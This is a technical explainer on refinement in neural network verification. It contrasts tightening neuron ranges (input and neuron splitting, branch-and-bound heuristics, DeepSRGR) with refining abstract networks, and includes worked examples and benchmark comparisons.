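# Refinement in neural network verification: tightening neuron ranges or refining an abstract network

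## Over-approximation, spurious counterexamples and what can be refined

Neural network verification uses automated reasoning either to prove that a trained network behaves correctly on every input in a given region or to find an input in that region on which it does not. Testing can find such an input but cannot show that none exists. Proofs are in demand because tiny changes to an image can make an otherwise accurate classifier mislabel it, and because engineers have begun to build neural networks into systems, such as aircraft collision avoidance, where a rare wrong output could kill people.

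Testing every input is infeasible. A standard image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, so allowing just two values per pixel already gives 2⁷⁸⁴ images (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019, *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*). Exact reasoning about the network is also hard. The problem is NP-complete even for simple networks and properties, and it becomes exponentially harder as networks grow (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2019, *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*). Many verifiers therefore replace the network, or parts of it, with an over-approximation, which is easier to analyse and allows every behaviour of the original and possibly more. If the over-approximation is too loose, the verifier fails to prove a true property and has to make the approximation more exact, a step called refinement. It can refine either the ranges it has estimated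 for individual neurons or a smaller network it has substituted for the original.

### Networks, queries and answers

A feed-forward network passes a vector of numbers through a sequence of layers. Each neuron in a hidden layer computes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant (its bias) and applies an activation function. The most common activation function in this literature is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A hidden layer therefore computes Vᵢ = ReLU(WᵢVᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢ), where Vᵢ is the vector of values in layer i, Wᵢ contains the weights and Bᵢ contains the biases. The output layer computes the same sum without the ReLU.

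Elboher and colleagues give a small example network in which one input feeds two hidden neurons with weights 1 and −1, and these feed the output with weights 1 and 2. For the input 3, the hidden sums are 3 and −3, the ReLUs turn them into 3 and 0, and the output is 3. For the input −3, the hidden values after the ReLUs are 0 and 3, and the output is 6. The output is linear in the input on each side of zero, with a kink at zero where the ReLUs switch. A network with k ReLUs can have up to 2ᵏ combinations of active and inactive neurons, each with its own linear function, and an exact verifier may have to check many of them.

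A verification query ⟨N, P, Q⟩ consists of a network N, a condition P on the inputs and a condition Q on the outputs that describes a violation of the property. The query is SAT (satisfiable) if some input x₀, called a counterexample, satisfies both P(x₀) and Q(N(x₀)), which means the property is violated. It is UNSAT if no such input exists, so the property holds.

Papers define Q differently. Elboher and colleagues use it for the negation of the desired property. *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ostrovsky, Barrett and Katz, 2022) does the same, and writes the triple in the order ⟨P, N, Q⟩. *CLEVEREST* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses Q for the desired property itself, so a counterexample satisfies P and fails Q. In all three papers, SAT means that a counterexample exists.

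Researchers most often check local robustness, which requires the network to assign the same class to every input within distance ε of a given input x. If distance means the largest change in any coordinate, P describes a box around x. Q holds when some other class scores at least as high as the class of x. Other properties come from the application. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, uses 45 small networks of 310 neurons each. Zhao and colleagues check, among other properties of these networks, whether a distant intruder can ever lead to advice other than "clear of conflict".

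Such properties often compare several outputs, but some verification methods require a single output y and a violation of the form y > c. Elboher and colleagues convert properties to this form by adding a few neurons. To check whether y₂ > y₁ or y₂ > y₃, they add neurons that compute ReLU(y₂ − y₁) and ReLU(y₂ − y₃), then check whether their sum is positive.

A verifier is sound if its UNSAT answers are always right. It is complete if, given enough time, it either proves the property or returns a real counterexample. Over-approximation alone gives only soundness; completeness requires refinement or an exact solver. Software that implements a sound method can still give wrong answers. When Zhao and colleagues ran the tool of Elboher and colleagues on 90 ACAS Xu queries, it reported UNSAT on 28 abstract networks that had counterexamples. Some of the tool's developers confirmed the fault and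 attributed it to networks that mix very small and very large weights.

### Neuron ranges and the linear relaxation

The simplest over-approximation keeps only each neuron's range, a lower and an upper bound on its value over the whole input region. Interval arithmetic computes these ranges layer by layer. It bounds a sum by adding the terms' lower bounds and, separately, their upper bounds. Multiplying by a negative weight swaps the lower and upper bounds.

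*Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) shows how much precision interval arithmetic can lose. Its toy network takes the distance x of an approaching aircraft, between 4 and 6, and its angle y, between 1 and 5. The steering output should stay below 20. One hidden neuron computes 2x + 3y, with range [11, 27], and the other computes x + y, with range [5, 11]. The output is the first minus the second, so interval arithmetic gives [11 − 11, 27 − 5] = [0, 22], and the proof fails because the upper bound exceeds 20.

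Yet the network can never output 22, because the first neuron reaches 27 only at x = 6, y = 5, and the second falls to 5 only at x = 4, y = 1. Interval arithmetic treats the two neurons as independent even though both depend on the same inputs. Numerical analysts call this the dependency problem. Wang and colleagues' verifier, ReluVal, tracks formulas instead of numbers wherever it can. Both hidden sums are positive throughout the region, so the ReLUs change nothing and the output is x + 2y. Its range is [6, 16], so the property holds by a clear margin.

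Formulas of this kind remain exact after a ReLU only if its input keeps one sign. Let l and u be the lower and upper bounds on the input z of a ReLU. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU outputs z unchanged, and if u ≤ 0, it outputs zero. Both cases are linear, so the analysis loses no precision. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is called unstable (or "uncertain" in some papers), and no single linear formula describes it. ReluVal then uses numeric bounds instead, which lose the dependencies. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018), a follow-up by the same group, handles unstable neurons with a linear relaxation, as does DeepPoly, the verifier of Singh and colleagues.

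A linear relaxation encloses the ReLU between two straight lines:

- the upper line is u(z − l)/(u − l), which joins the points (l, 0) and (u, u);
- the lower line is αz, for some slope α between 0 and 1.

Two cases show that these lines enclose the ReLU. If z is negative, the ReLU outputs 0; αz is at most 0, and the upper line is at least 0 because z ≥ l. If z is zero or positive, the ReLU outputs z; αz is at most z, and the upper line exceeds z by −l(u − z)/(u − l), which is nonnegative as long as z ≤ u.

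For the range [−2, 2], the upper line is 0.5z + 1. It is exact at both ends, but its error grows to 1 at z = 0, where the ReLU outputs 0. In general, the upper line's largest error is −lu/(u − l), at z = 0. If the verifier can tighten the range to [−1, 1], the largest error drops to 0.5. If it can show that z is never negative, the error vanishes. Tighter bounds on a neuron therefore bring the lines closer to the ReLU, which in turn gives tighter bounds on the neurons in later layers.

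The slope α of the lower line can be chosen. With α = 0 the line is exact for negative z but off by 2 at z = 2, and with α = 1 it is exact for positive z but off by 2 at z = −2. DeepPoly uses whichever of these two slopes leaves the smaller area between the upper and lower lines. Singh and colleagues reject keeping both lower lines as constraints, because the number of constraints could then grow exponentially as the analysis moves through the layers. More recent verifiers treat α as a parameter to optimise. The upper line is completely determined by l and u, so only a tighter range can improve it.

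In an example from Singh and colleagues, the relaxation gives a tighter bound than intervals but still over-approximates. Two inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1. Two hidden neurons compute x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, each with range [−2, 2], and a neuron in the next layer adds their ReLUs. Intervals bound each ReLU by 2 and the sum by 4. The relaxation bounds the sum by 0.5(x₁ + x₂) + 1 + 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 1. The x₂ terms cancel to leave x₁ + 2, so the relaxation bounds the sum by 3, while its true maximum is 2.

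Suppose we want to prove the property that this sum stays below 2.5. The property is true, but neither approximation can prove it. At x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, the relaxation lets each ReLU output 1.5, for a sum of 3, whereas the real network computes 1 + 1 = 2. This input is a spurious counterexample because it violates the property in the over-approximation but satisfies it in the real network.

### The refinement loop

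The idea of learning from such failures comes from hardware and software verification. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2000) addresses a problem in model checking, which explores the possible states of a system exhaustively and becomes impractical when there are too many. The method, now known as CEGAR, first groups states together into a smaller abstract model and checks the property on that model. If the check produces a spurious counterexample, the method refines the abstraction and checks again.

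Their example is a traffic light that cycles through red, green and yellow. The property to verify is that the light always returns to red. If the abstract model merges green and yellow into one state, "go", it allows an endless run of red, go, go, go, which violates the property even though the real light never behaves that way. Splitting "go" back into green and yellow removes this run.

The algorithm by Clarke and colleagues follows the spurious run to the first point where no real run matches it and splits the abstract state there, which guarantees that this counterexample cannot recur. The coarsest such split would keep the model smallest, but they proved that finding it is NP-hard and used a faster heuristic instead. On a Fujitsu chip design with about 500 latches, which their model checker could not handle without abstraction, three refinement steps were enough to uncover a subtle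 error.

For neural networks the loop looks much the same. *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (2022) describes it for an abstract network N′ that stands in for N:

1. Build N′ so that if ⟨N′, P, Q⟩ is UNSAT, then ⟨N, P, Q⟩ is UNSAT as well.
2. Run a verifier on ⟨N′, P, Q⟩. If it answers UNSAT, the property holds of N and the loop ends.
3. Otherwise take the counterexample x₀ and evaluate N on it. If N(x₀) satisfies Q, the counterexample is real and the loop ends with SAT.
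4. If not, x₀ is spurious. Refine N′ and go back to step 2.

A proof carries over to the original network because the over-approximation omits none of its violations. Elboher and colleagues ensure this by making the abstract network's output at least as large as the original's on every input. Suppose the violation is y > c. If the abstract output never exceeds c, neither does the original output. An abstract output above c may reflect a real violation in the original network or only the gap between the two outputs. Deciding which requires evaluating the original network, but one ordinary evaluation at x₀ is enough. Clarke and colleagues, by contrast, needed a special algorithm to decide whether an abstract run was spurious.

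Step 2 takes the most computation. Zhao and colleagues state that the verifier must be sound, or an UNSAT answer proves nothing, and that the loop often also needs it to be complete and able to produce a counterexample. Methods that only propagate ranges do not meet the second requirement by themselves. In the steering example, the interval [0, 22] shows that the proof failed but does not identify an input at which it failed. A range method must therefore construct a counterexample before it can use one to guide refinement.

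A spurious counterexample may only show that the approximation is too loose, or it may also determine what to refine. The refinement step may or may not guarantee that the same input cannot come back as a spurious counterexample. Elboher and colleagues reserve the name CEGAR for the variant in which the spurious input guides the refinement so that it rules that input out. In the general scheme of Ostrovsky and colleagues, the refined network only has to allow strictly fewer behaviours than the previous one, "hopefully eliminating many spurious counterexamples".

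Their scheme still terminates, provided that finitely many refinement steps restore the original network. Ostrovsky and colleagues state that the whole loop is sound and complete if the verifier in step 2 is. They acknowledge that this guarantee has limited value, because a loop that returns to the original network has spent time on every abstract query without saving any. In range refinement, by contrast, the network never changes, and the relaxation becomes exact once the verifier has split the problem into cases small enough that none contains an unstable neuron.

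### Two things to refine

Zhao and colleagues distinguish the two families of refinement techniques. They write that abstraction reduces accuracy and that refinement techniques, "guided by counterexamples", refine either "the estimated output ranges" or "the abstract network". The preceding lines of their paper make clear that "output ranges" refers to the output of each neuron, not the output of the whole network.

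They cite four works on refining neuron ranges. Two are DeepPoly and ReluVal. The third is DeepSRGR, presented in *Improving Neural Network Verification through Spurious Region Guided Refinement* (2020), which uses the entire region where the relaxed network violates the property. The fourth, by Zhang, Shinn and colleagues (2020), is a method for recurrent networks, which process sequences. They cite two works on refining the abstract network. Elboher and colleagues merge neurons and split them again, while Ostrovsky and colleagues cut connections and later restore them in convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition.

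An example from Ostrovsky and colleagues shows how to refine a network instead of a range. They start from a network whose output is 0 for every input between −1 and 1. To abstract it, they delete one hidden neuron and turn another into a free input that may take any value in [−1, 1], the range it had before. The abstract network's output can reach 2, which is low enough to prove that the original output never reaches 5, but trying to prove that it stays below 1 produces a spurious counterexample. They refine the network by restoring the deleted neuron and its connections, so that the freed neuron depends on the input again. Tightening [−1, 1] would not help, because that range is already exact and the spurious counterexample comes from the lost dependence on the input.

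The same example also shows that the families are connected. The abstract network is a valid over-approximation only because the verifier has computed a sound range for the neuron it disconnected. If that range is loose, the abstract network is loose too. Tighter ranges would therefore make the initial abstract network more precise in a method of this kind, but only restoring connections can recover the lost dependencies.

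Li, Song and Li (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, make the same distinction under different names. In structural refinement, a method simplifies the network's topology and later restores detail. In dataflow refinement, the network stays whole and the approximation lies in the numerical bounds on its intermediate values. Their dataflow category is broader than the 2022 list because it includes the branch-and-bound verifiers that now dominate the field. These verifiers split a query into cases, compute bounds for each, and split again wherever the bounds are inconclusive. The two classifications agree on the works that both papers cite, with DeepPoly and ReluVal on the dataflow side and the work of Elboher and colleagues on the structural side.

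The 2022 paper describes both families as "guided by counterexamples", but Li and colleagues hold that only structural methods explicitly use CEGAR. They call dataflow refinement "blind" because it chooses the next split by the width of a neuron's range or by how much a split should help on average. Fu Song is an author of both papers, so the difference may reflect a changed view more than a dispute between research groups.

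The original papers mostly support the later view. DeepPoly uses refinement to prove robustness to image rotation, by cutting the interval of angles into smaller pieces and analysing each separately, without a counterexample. When it cannot prove an ordinary robustness property, it only reports that it cannot. When the output bounds are inconclusive, ReluVal halves the range of an input chosen for its estimated influence on the output. Wang and colleagues say only that this is "in spirit similar to abstraction refinement". A survey, *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019), also uses the label loosely. It describes CEGAR in a footnote as a search strategy that runs from abstract to concrete, which would fit nearly any refinement method. Of the range methods on the 2022 list, DeepSRGR has the best claim to the label, though its refinement is guided by a region rather than a single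 input.

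## Refining neuron ranges by splitting inputs and neurons

Most range refinement divides a region into parts, because a bound that is too loose over the whole region may be tight enough over half of it. The verifier can divide the region by splitting the range of an input, or by fixing an unstable neuron as active in one part and inactive in the other.

### Cutting the range of an input

The function f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals |x|, so its maximum on [−1, 1] is 1. Interval arithmetic gives x and −x the same range, [−1, 1], so it bounds each ReLU by 1 and their sum by 2. If the input range is split at 0, the first ReLU outputs 0 and the second at most 1 on [−1, 0], and the reverse holds on [0, 1]. The upper bound on each half is then 1, which is exact.

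The cut removes the error because neither neuron is unstable in either half. A cut at 0.5 would remove less of it, because intervals still give an upper bound of 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 on [−1, 0.5]. A better relaxation would need no cut, since the upper lines of the two ReLUs over [−1, 1], 0.5x + 0.5 and −0.5x + 0.5, add up to 1. A verifier can therefore spend its time on more cases or on tighter bounds for each case, and much of the research on splitting is about this trade-off.

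ReluVal, the 2018 verifier by Wang and colleagues, combines input bisection with symbolic intervals. It bounds each neuron below and above with linear formulas in the inputs. When a weight is positive, the lower formula contributes to the next neuron's lower bound and the upper formula to its upper bound. A negative weight swaps them. At an unstable neuron, ReluVal replaces the lower formula with 0. If the upper formula can be negative somewhere in the region, ReluVal replaces it with its largest value there, and otherwise keeps it. Smaller regions need fewer of these replacements.

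To choose which input to halve, ReluVal bounds the gradient of the output with respect to each input. It works backwards through the network, using a gradient of 1 for an active ReLU, 0 for an inactive one and the interval [0, 1] for an unstable one. It then multiplies each input's largest possible gradient by the width of that input's range to get a smear value, and halves the input with the highest smear value. In the steering example, the output is x + 2y, with x in [4, 6] and y in [1, 5]. The smear values are 1 × 2 = 2 for x and 2 × 4 = 8 for y, so ReluVal would halve y. Even with plain intervals, halving y lowers the upper bound from 22 to 20, which just meets the limit in the paper. Halving x would only lower it to 21.

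The gradient bounds also make some splits unnecessary. If the gradient for an input has the same sign throughout the region, the output is largest at one end of that input's range and smallest at the other, so ReluVal checks the two ends instead of splitting the range.

Wang and colleagues prove that bisection converges. If each input range is cut into N equal parts, the error in the width of the output range is at most 2Lw/N, where w is the width of the input region and L bounds how fast the computed output range can grow as the input region widens. Enough cuts therefore settle any property that holds with a positive margin. If the output's true maximum exactly equals the limit set by the property, bisection may never settle it, because the error bound shrinks as N grows but never reaches zero. In practice, ReluVal stops after a preset number of iterations and reports a timeout.

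In 2018, Wang and colleagues reported that ReluVal was on average 200 times faster than Reluplex, an exact solver from 2017, on 15 ACAS Xu properties. The speedup varied widely between properties. For one property, which covers all 45 networks, Reluplex ran for more than five days without finishing, while ReluVal took about four hours. For another, the two tools took almost the same time: 123,420 seconds for Reluplex and 117,243 for ReluVal.

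Choosing which input to cut accounted for much of the speed. Compared with cutting the inputs in a fixed order, it reduced the average depth of the tree of cuts by only 11%, but running time by up to 96%. A small reduction in depth can save a lot of time because each extra level of the tree can double the number of pieces.

DeepPoly's refinement for image rotations also splits a range, that of the rotation angle, which is not an input to the network. Singh and colleagues enclose all the rotated images in a box, with a range for each pixel. A wide range of angles makes a large box that contains many images that are not rotations of the original. Splitting the range of angles shrinks the ranges of many pixels at once, because a single parameter generates the whole set of images. When each pixel can change independently, there is no such parameter to split.

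### Fixing a neuron as active or inactive

Neuron splitting divides the region by the sign of a neuron's input z instead of splitting the input ranges. The neuron is active when z ≥ 0 and inactive when z ≤ 0, so it is stable in both cases and contributes no relaxation error.

This is enough to prove that the output of the network ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) stays below 2.5 when both inputs are in [−1, 1]. The linear relaxation could not prove this because its upper bound on the output was 3.

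1. Fix the first neuron as inactive. Only the second ReLU remains, and its upper line gives 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 1, which is at most 2. This case is proved.
2. Fix the first neuron as active. The bound becomes (x₁ + x₂) + 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 1, which still reaches 3, so this case needs another split.
3. Fix the second neuron as active too. The output is 2x₁, which is at most 2.
4. Fix the second neuron as inactive instead. The output is x₁ + x₂, which is again at most 2.

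Each split removes at least one unstable neuron from both cases, and stable neurons stay stable because each case covers fewer inputs. The procedure therefore always ends, with at most k splits on any path if k neurons are unstable at the start. At the end of a path the network is linear, and each fixed neuron adds one linear inequality that the inputs must satisfy. If P and Q are also linear, a linear program (the task of optimising a linear function under linear inequalities) settles the case exactly. This gives either a proof or a real counterexample, so the method is complete.

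Splitting k unstable neurons can produce 2ᵏ final cases, more than a billion for k = 30. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) describes the search tree as growing exponentially and explains that verifiers tighten their bounds after each split to slow this growth. Good bounds close many cases early, so the proof above needed three final cases instead of four. Other combinations of signs cover almost no inputs. For example, in f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), both neurons can be active only at x = 0.

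### Why the number of inputs matters

Cutting every input range into ten parts produces 10⁵ boxes for an ACAS Xu network, which has five inputs, and 10⁷⁸⁴ for a handwritten digit image with 784 pixels. Bisection can avoid building the whole grid, but halving one pixel's range usually changes the output bound very little. ReluVal's results on a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 512 neurons reflect this. It proved 956 of 1,000 images robust when no pixel could change by more than 1, and 721 when the limit was 2. The share dropped quickly towards zero as the limit rose to 5.

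Neuron splitting is no better than input splitting in the worst case, since an image network can have thousands of unstable neurons. But one neuron can combine many pixels, so a single neuron split can remove an error that would take many input splits to reduce. Input splits, however, tighten the ranges in every layer, while a neuron split may not tighten those in earlier layers.

*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) compared the two kinds of split within one framework. On 188 ACAS Xu properties, its best method, which split inputs, settled 98.4% within an hour, while Reluplex settled 79.3% in two hours. The type of split mattered less than recomputing tight neuron ranges for each case, which helped both kinds. A simple version that split neurons performed almost as well as one that always halved the widest input.

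On convolutional networks trained on handwritten digits, the method that had done best on ACAS Xu fell far behind. It compares inputs by estimating the bound after cutting each one, which is slow with 784 inputs. Splitting neurons instead was not enough, since Reluplex and three other tools that do this timed out after 100 seconds on every easy property. Only BaBSR, a branch-and-bound method by Bunel and colleagues, handled these networks, and it differed from the others in how it chose the next neuron to split.

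### Choosing the next neuron

Branch-and-bound verifiers usually rewrite the query so that the property holds exactly when a single output is always positive. They prove a case by finding a positive lower bound on that output. The best split raises this bound the most, and the surest way to find it is to try splitting every unstable neuron and compute the bounds of both resulting cases. That search is far too slow for large networks, so practical rules approximate it.

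BaBSR estimates the gain for each neuron from quantities it can compute in one backward pass through the network. Let [l, u] be the range of the neuron's input, b its bias and r = u/(u − l) the slope of the upper line. Let ν measure the neuron's influence on the output, with the sign reversed, so that ν is positive if a larger neuron value lowers the output. The score is

|min(rνb, (r − 1)νb) − rl·max(ν, 0)|.

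The first part estimates how the bias's contribution changes when the slope r becomes 0 or 1. In the second part, −rl equals −lu/(u − l), the largest error of the upper line. This part contributes to the score only if ν is positive, because otherwise the lower bound on the output doesn't depend on the upper line. With no bias and ν = 1, a neuron with range [−2, 2] scores 1 and one with range [−1, 1] scores 0.5.

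The estimate takes little compute because it ignores most side effects of a split. It leaves out how the split changes the influence of neurons in earlier layers, and it treats neurons in the same layer as unrelated. Bunel and colleagues built small networks whose neurons were strongly correlated within each layer, and on these BaBSR was among the worst of the methods that split neurons. They also suspected that the scores become less reliable after many splits.

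Filtered Smart Branching (FSB), which De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition*, uses such scores only to shortlist at most two neurons from each layer. It picks the neuron with the highest modified BaBSR score, which favours splits that help both cases, and the neuron with the largest relaxation error weighted by its influence. FSB then tentatively splits each shortlisted neuron, computes quick lower bounds for the two cases, and chooses the neuron whose worse case has the highest bound.

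De Palma and colleagues tested both rules on three convolutional networks, with the same method for computing bounds. The table shows averages per property.

| Network | BaBSR's rule: time, cases, timeouts | FSB: time, cases, timeouts |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 823 s, 146,700, 20% | 546 s, 85,434, 12% |
| Wide | 524 s, 67,496, 11% | 247 s, 20,324, 6% |
| Deep | 234 s, 15,443, 4% | 32 s, 1,702, 0% |

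The trial splits added little to the running time, most of which went to computing the final bounds for each case. The gain was largest on the deep network, where FSB needed about a ninth of the cases. The results date from 2021, but the rule is still in use. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes FSB as the best heuristic implemented in α-β-CROWN, a widely used branch-and-bound verifier, and treats it as a special case of looking one split ahead.

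A split directly changes the range of one neuron. Whether it is worth recomputing the ranges in later layers depends on the network. Recomputing them all with linear programs helped Bunel and colleagues on ACAS Xu, but the version that did this on the digit networks could not solve any properties. De Palma and colleagues computed these ranges only once, before any split. On the Base network, this raised the average number of cases from 56,824 to 97,219 but cut the average time from 385 to 329 seconds. A less precise refinement step can therefore reduce the total time if it is fast enough.

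The same approach works for activation functions that are curved throughout, such as tanh. However, splitting does not make these functions linear, and the termination argument for ReLUs does not apply. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024) scores each possible split by estimating the output bound it would produce. The estimate reuses linear bounds saved from the first analysis, which avoids a full pass through the network.

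### Splitting neurons in recurrent networks

A recurrent network processes a sequence one step at a time and feeds its hidden state into the next step. Verifiers can unroll it into a feed-forward network with one set of layers per step, but a relaxation error at an early step spreads through all the later steps.

Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, therefore split neurons at early steps first. Their verifier computes bounds on the score of each class and starts refining if any other class has an upper bound at least as high as the correct class's lower bound. To choose neurons, it uses SHAP, a technique that estimates how much each part of a model contributes to the model's output. The verifier ranks the unstable neurons by the size of their SHAP values, keeps the top five and splits them in order of time step. After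 each split, it recomputes the bounds for the remaining steps.

They illustrate this with two unstable neurons, one at each step of a two-step network. The correct class has a lower bound of 0.18 and its strongest rival an upper bound of 0.21, so the first verification attempt fails. Splitting the neuron at step one gives bounds of 0.23 against 0.19 in one case and 0.27 against 0.17 in the other. Both cases pass, so the neuron at step two doesn't have to be split.

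Lin and Hong raised the size of the allowed perturbation until the verifier without refinement failed, then checked whether adding refinement made the proof succeed at that size. They used 50 samples per dataset and at most 31 refinements per configuration. For networks with 64 hidden neurons on images reshaped into eight-step sequences, refinement recovered 32 of 50 failed proofs with ReLU and 30 of 50 with tanh. With 32 steps, it recovered 12 with ReLU and 4 with tanh. On sequences of pen strokes with 30 to 45 steps, refinement often recovered fewer than 10, and in two tanh configurations it recovered none.

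The decline occurs because the number of splits stays fixed while the error accumulates over more steps. This fixed limit also makes the method sound but incomplete, so if verification still fails after refinement, the query remains undecided. The experiments compare refinement only with no refinement. They show that splitting a few neurons helps, but they don't test whether SHAP selects better neurons than a score that takes less computation, such as BaBSR's.

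The 2022 list of range refinements includes a recurrent-network method by Zhang, Shinn and colleagues (2020), who address the different problem of computing which hidden states a network can reach. They study networks trained on decision tasks from cognitive neuroscience. They propagate polytopes (regions with flat faces) through the network and look for invariants, which are conditions that hold at every step. They name counterexample-guided abstraction refinement as a third technique.

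### What triggers a split and what directs it

Most of these methods produce a concrete input when a proof fails. ReluVal runs the network at the midpoint of each undecided piece. BaBSR runs it at the input where the relaxed output is lowest, and De Palma and colleagues run it at an approximation of that input. If the network violates the property there, the search ends with a real counterexample. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes a failed bound with a spurious counterexample as the condition for splitting. However, none of these methods uses the input to decide where to split next.

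| Method | What triggers refinement | What directs it |
|---|---|---|
| ReluVal | Inconclusive output range, no violation at the midpoint | Gradient bound times input width |
| DeepPoly, for rotations | Range of angles too wide for one box | Cuts in the range of angles |
| BaBSR | Lower bound not positive, counterexample spurious | Estimated gain in the bound |
| FSB | Lower bound not positive, counterexample spurious | Bounds after trial splits |
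| Lin and Hong | Bounds of the classes overlap | SHAP ranking, earliest step first |
| Zhang and colleagues | Spurious counterexample, by their description | The same counterexample, by their description |

Only the method of Zhang and colleagues meets the strict definition, in which the spurious input guides the refinement so that the refinement rules that input out. This judgment relies on their own description of the method. Li and colleagues call dataflow refinement "blind", a label that fits BaBSR and FSB. It also fits Lin and Hong's ranking, because they compute the SHAP values from random perturbations of the input.

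The difference is visible in the two-neuron network from the proof above. Suppose the relaxation returns the spurious counterexample x₁ = x₂ = 1, where the relaxed output is 3 and the real output is 2. The first neuron's input is 2, at the end of its range, where the upper line is exact. The second neuron's input is 0, where the error is largest, so it causes the entire gap. Splitting the first neuron would leave the same counterexample in the active case, with the same relaxed output, while splitting the second would eliminate it. BaBSR and FSB rate the two neurons equally, because the neurons have the same range, bias and influence on the output.

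A split can eliminate a spurious counterexample without shortening the proof. After a split on the second neuron, another spurious counterexample, (x₁, x₂) = (1, −1), replaces the first, again with a relaxed output of 3. The proof needs three final cases whichever neuron is split first.

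## Refining neuron ranges from the region that violates the property

The relaxation bounds the output of the two-neuron network by x₁ + 2, so it allows an output of 2.5 or more only where x₁ ≥ 0.5. Both spurious counterexamples, (1, 1) and (1, −1), lie in this region. A verifier can recompute the neuron ranges for this region alone instead of splitting a neuron. Each hidden sum then lies in [−0.5, 2] rather than [−2, 2], and its upper line becomes 0.8z + 0.4. The two upper lines add up to 1.6x₁ + 0.8, which is at most 2.4. This proves that the output stays below 2.5.

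Pengfei Yang and colleagues automate this idea in DeepSRGR, which they present in *Improving Neural Network Verification through Spurious Region Guided Refinement*. DeepSRGR runs DeepPoly first and refines only when DeepPoly fails to prove the property.

### How DeepSRGR works

Yang and colleagues focus on local robustness. Call the correct class's score minus a rival class's score the margin over that rival. The network is robust if its margin over every rival is positive throughout the input region. DeepSRGR proceeds as follows:

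1. Run DeepPoly on the input region. If its lower bound on every margin is positive, the property holds.
2. Otherwise choose a rival for which this bound is zero or negative. Collect all the linear constraints that DeepPoly has derived and add the negated property, margin ≤ 0.
3. Use linear programming to check whether any values of the inputs and neurons satisfy all the constraints together. If none do, this rival can never win, and DeepSRGR moves on to the next one.
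4. If some do, minimise and maximise each input and each unstable neuron under the constraints. The results are their new ranges, which may show that some of the unstable neurons are stable.
5. Run DeepPoly again with the new ranges. If the lower bound on the margin is now positive, this rival can never win. Otherwise return to step 3 with the new constraints.

The values that satisfy the constraints in step 2 form what Yang and colleagues call a potential spurious region. It is only potentially spurious because it may contain a real counterexample, in which case refinement cannot empty it. If the region is still not empty after a preset number of rounds, normally five, DeepSRGR returns "unknown". To prove robustness, it must rule out every rival label.

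The linear programs can use a tighter relaxation than DeepPoly, which keeps only one lower line per unstable neuron. Each neuron has its own variable in a linear program, so keeping both lower lines adds only one constraint per unstable neuron.

After DeepSRGR rules out a rival class, it checks each remaining rival with the added constraint that the correct class scores at least as high as the rivals already ruled out. This makes the later regions smaller, so DeepSRGR starts with the region that looks smallest, judging by DeepPoly's lower bound on the margin.

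### A worked example

Yang and colleagues illustrate the method with two inputs between −1 and 1 and two outputs, y₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and y₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 2.5). The property y₂ − y₁ > 0 is true because the smallest value of y₂ − y₁ is 0.5.

The input of the second ReLU lies in [0.5, 4.5], so this neuron is stable and y₂ = x₁ + x₂ + 2.5. The input of the first lies in [−2, 2], so DeepPoly bounds y₁ from above by 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 1. Subtracting this from y₂ gives

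y₂ − y₁ ≥ 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ + 1.5,

which falls to −0.5 at x₁ = x₂ = −1. The first attempt fails.

DeepSRGR now adds the negated property, y₂ − y₁ ≤ 0. The constraints can hold together only if 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ + 1.5 ≤ 0, which simplifies to x₁ + 3x₂ ≤ −3. This leaves a triangle within the square of possible inputs, with corners (−1, −1), (0, −1) and (−1, −2/3). DeepSRGR then solves six linear programs to minimise and maximise x₁, x₂ and x₁ − x₂ over the triangle, which gives the ranges for the second run.

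| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Range of x₁ | [−1, 1] | [−1, 0] |
| Range of x₂ | [−1, 1] | [−1, −2/3] |
| Range of x₁ − x₂ | [−2, 2] | [−1/3, 1] |
| Upper line for y₁ | 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 1 | 0.75(x₁ − x₂) + 0.25 |
| Lower bound on y₂ − y₁ | −0.5 | 0.25 |

With the new upper line, y₂ − y₁ ≥ 0.25x₁ + 1.75x₂ + 2.25. This bound is smallest at x₁ = x₂ = −1, where it equals 0.25, so the property holds.

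The first neuron is still unstable after the refinement, but the proof succeeds because the upper line's largest error has dropped from 1 to 0.25. In a network this small, splitting the neuron would have been easier. If it is inactive, y₂ − y₁ = x₁ + x₂ + 2.5, and if it is active, y₂ − y₁ = 2x₂ + 2.5. Both are at least 0.5.

### Why the tightened ranges are sound

The range [−1/3, 1] for x₁ − x₂ does not hold for every input. At (1, −1), for example, the difference is 2. The proof is still sound because the first run already rules out this input as a counterexample. That run's lower bound on y₂ − y₁ at (1, −1) is 0.5 − 1.5 + 1.5 = 0.5.

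The same reasoning works for every input. DeepPoly's constraints hold for all real behaviours of the network, and a real counterexample also satisfies the negated property. Every real counterexample therefore lies in the suspect region, and its neuron values lie within the tightened ranges. If the second run shows that nothing within those ranges violates the property, no counterexample exists. Yang and colleagues prove that each new abstraction still contains every real behaviour in the suspect region, so the argument holds in every round.

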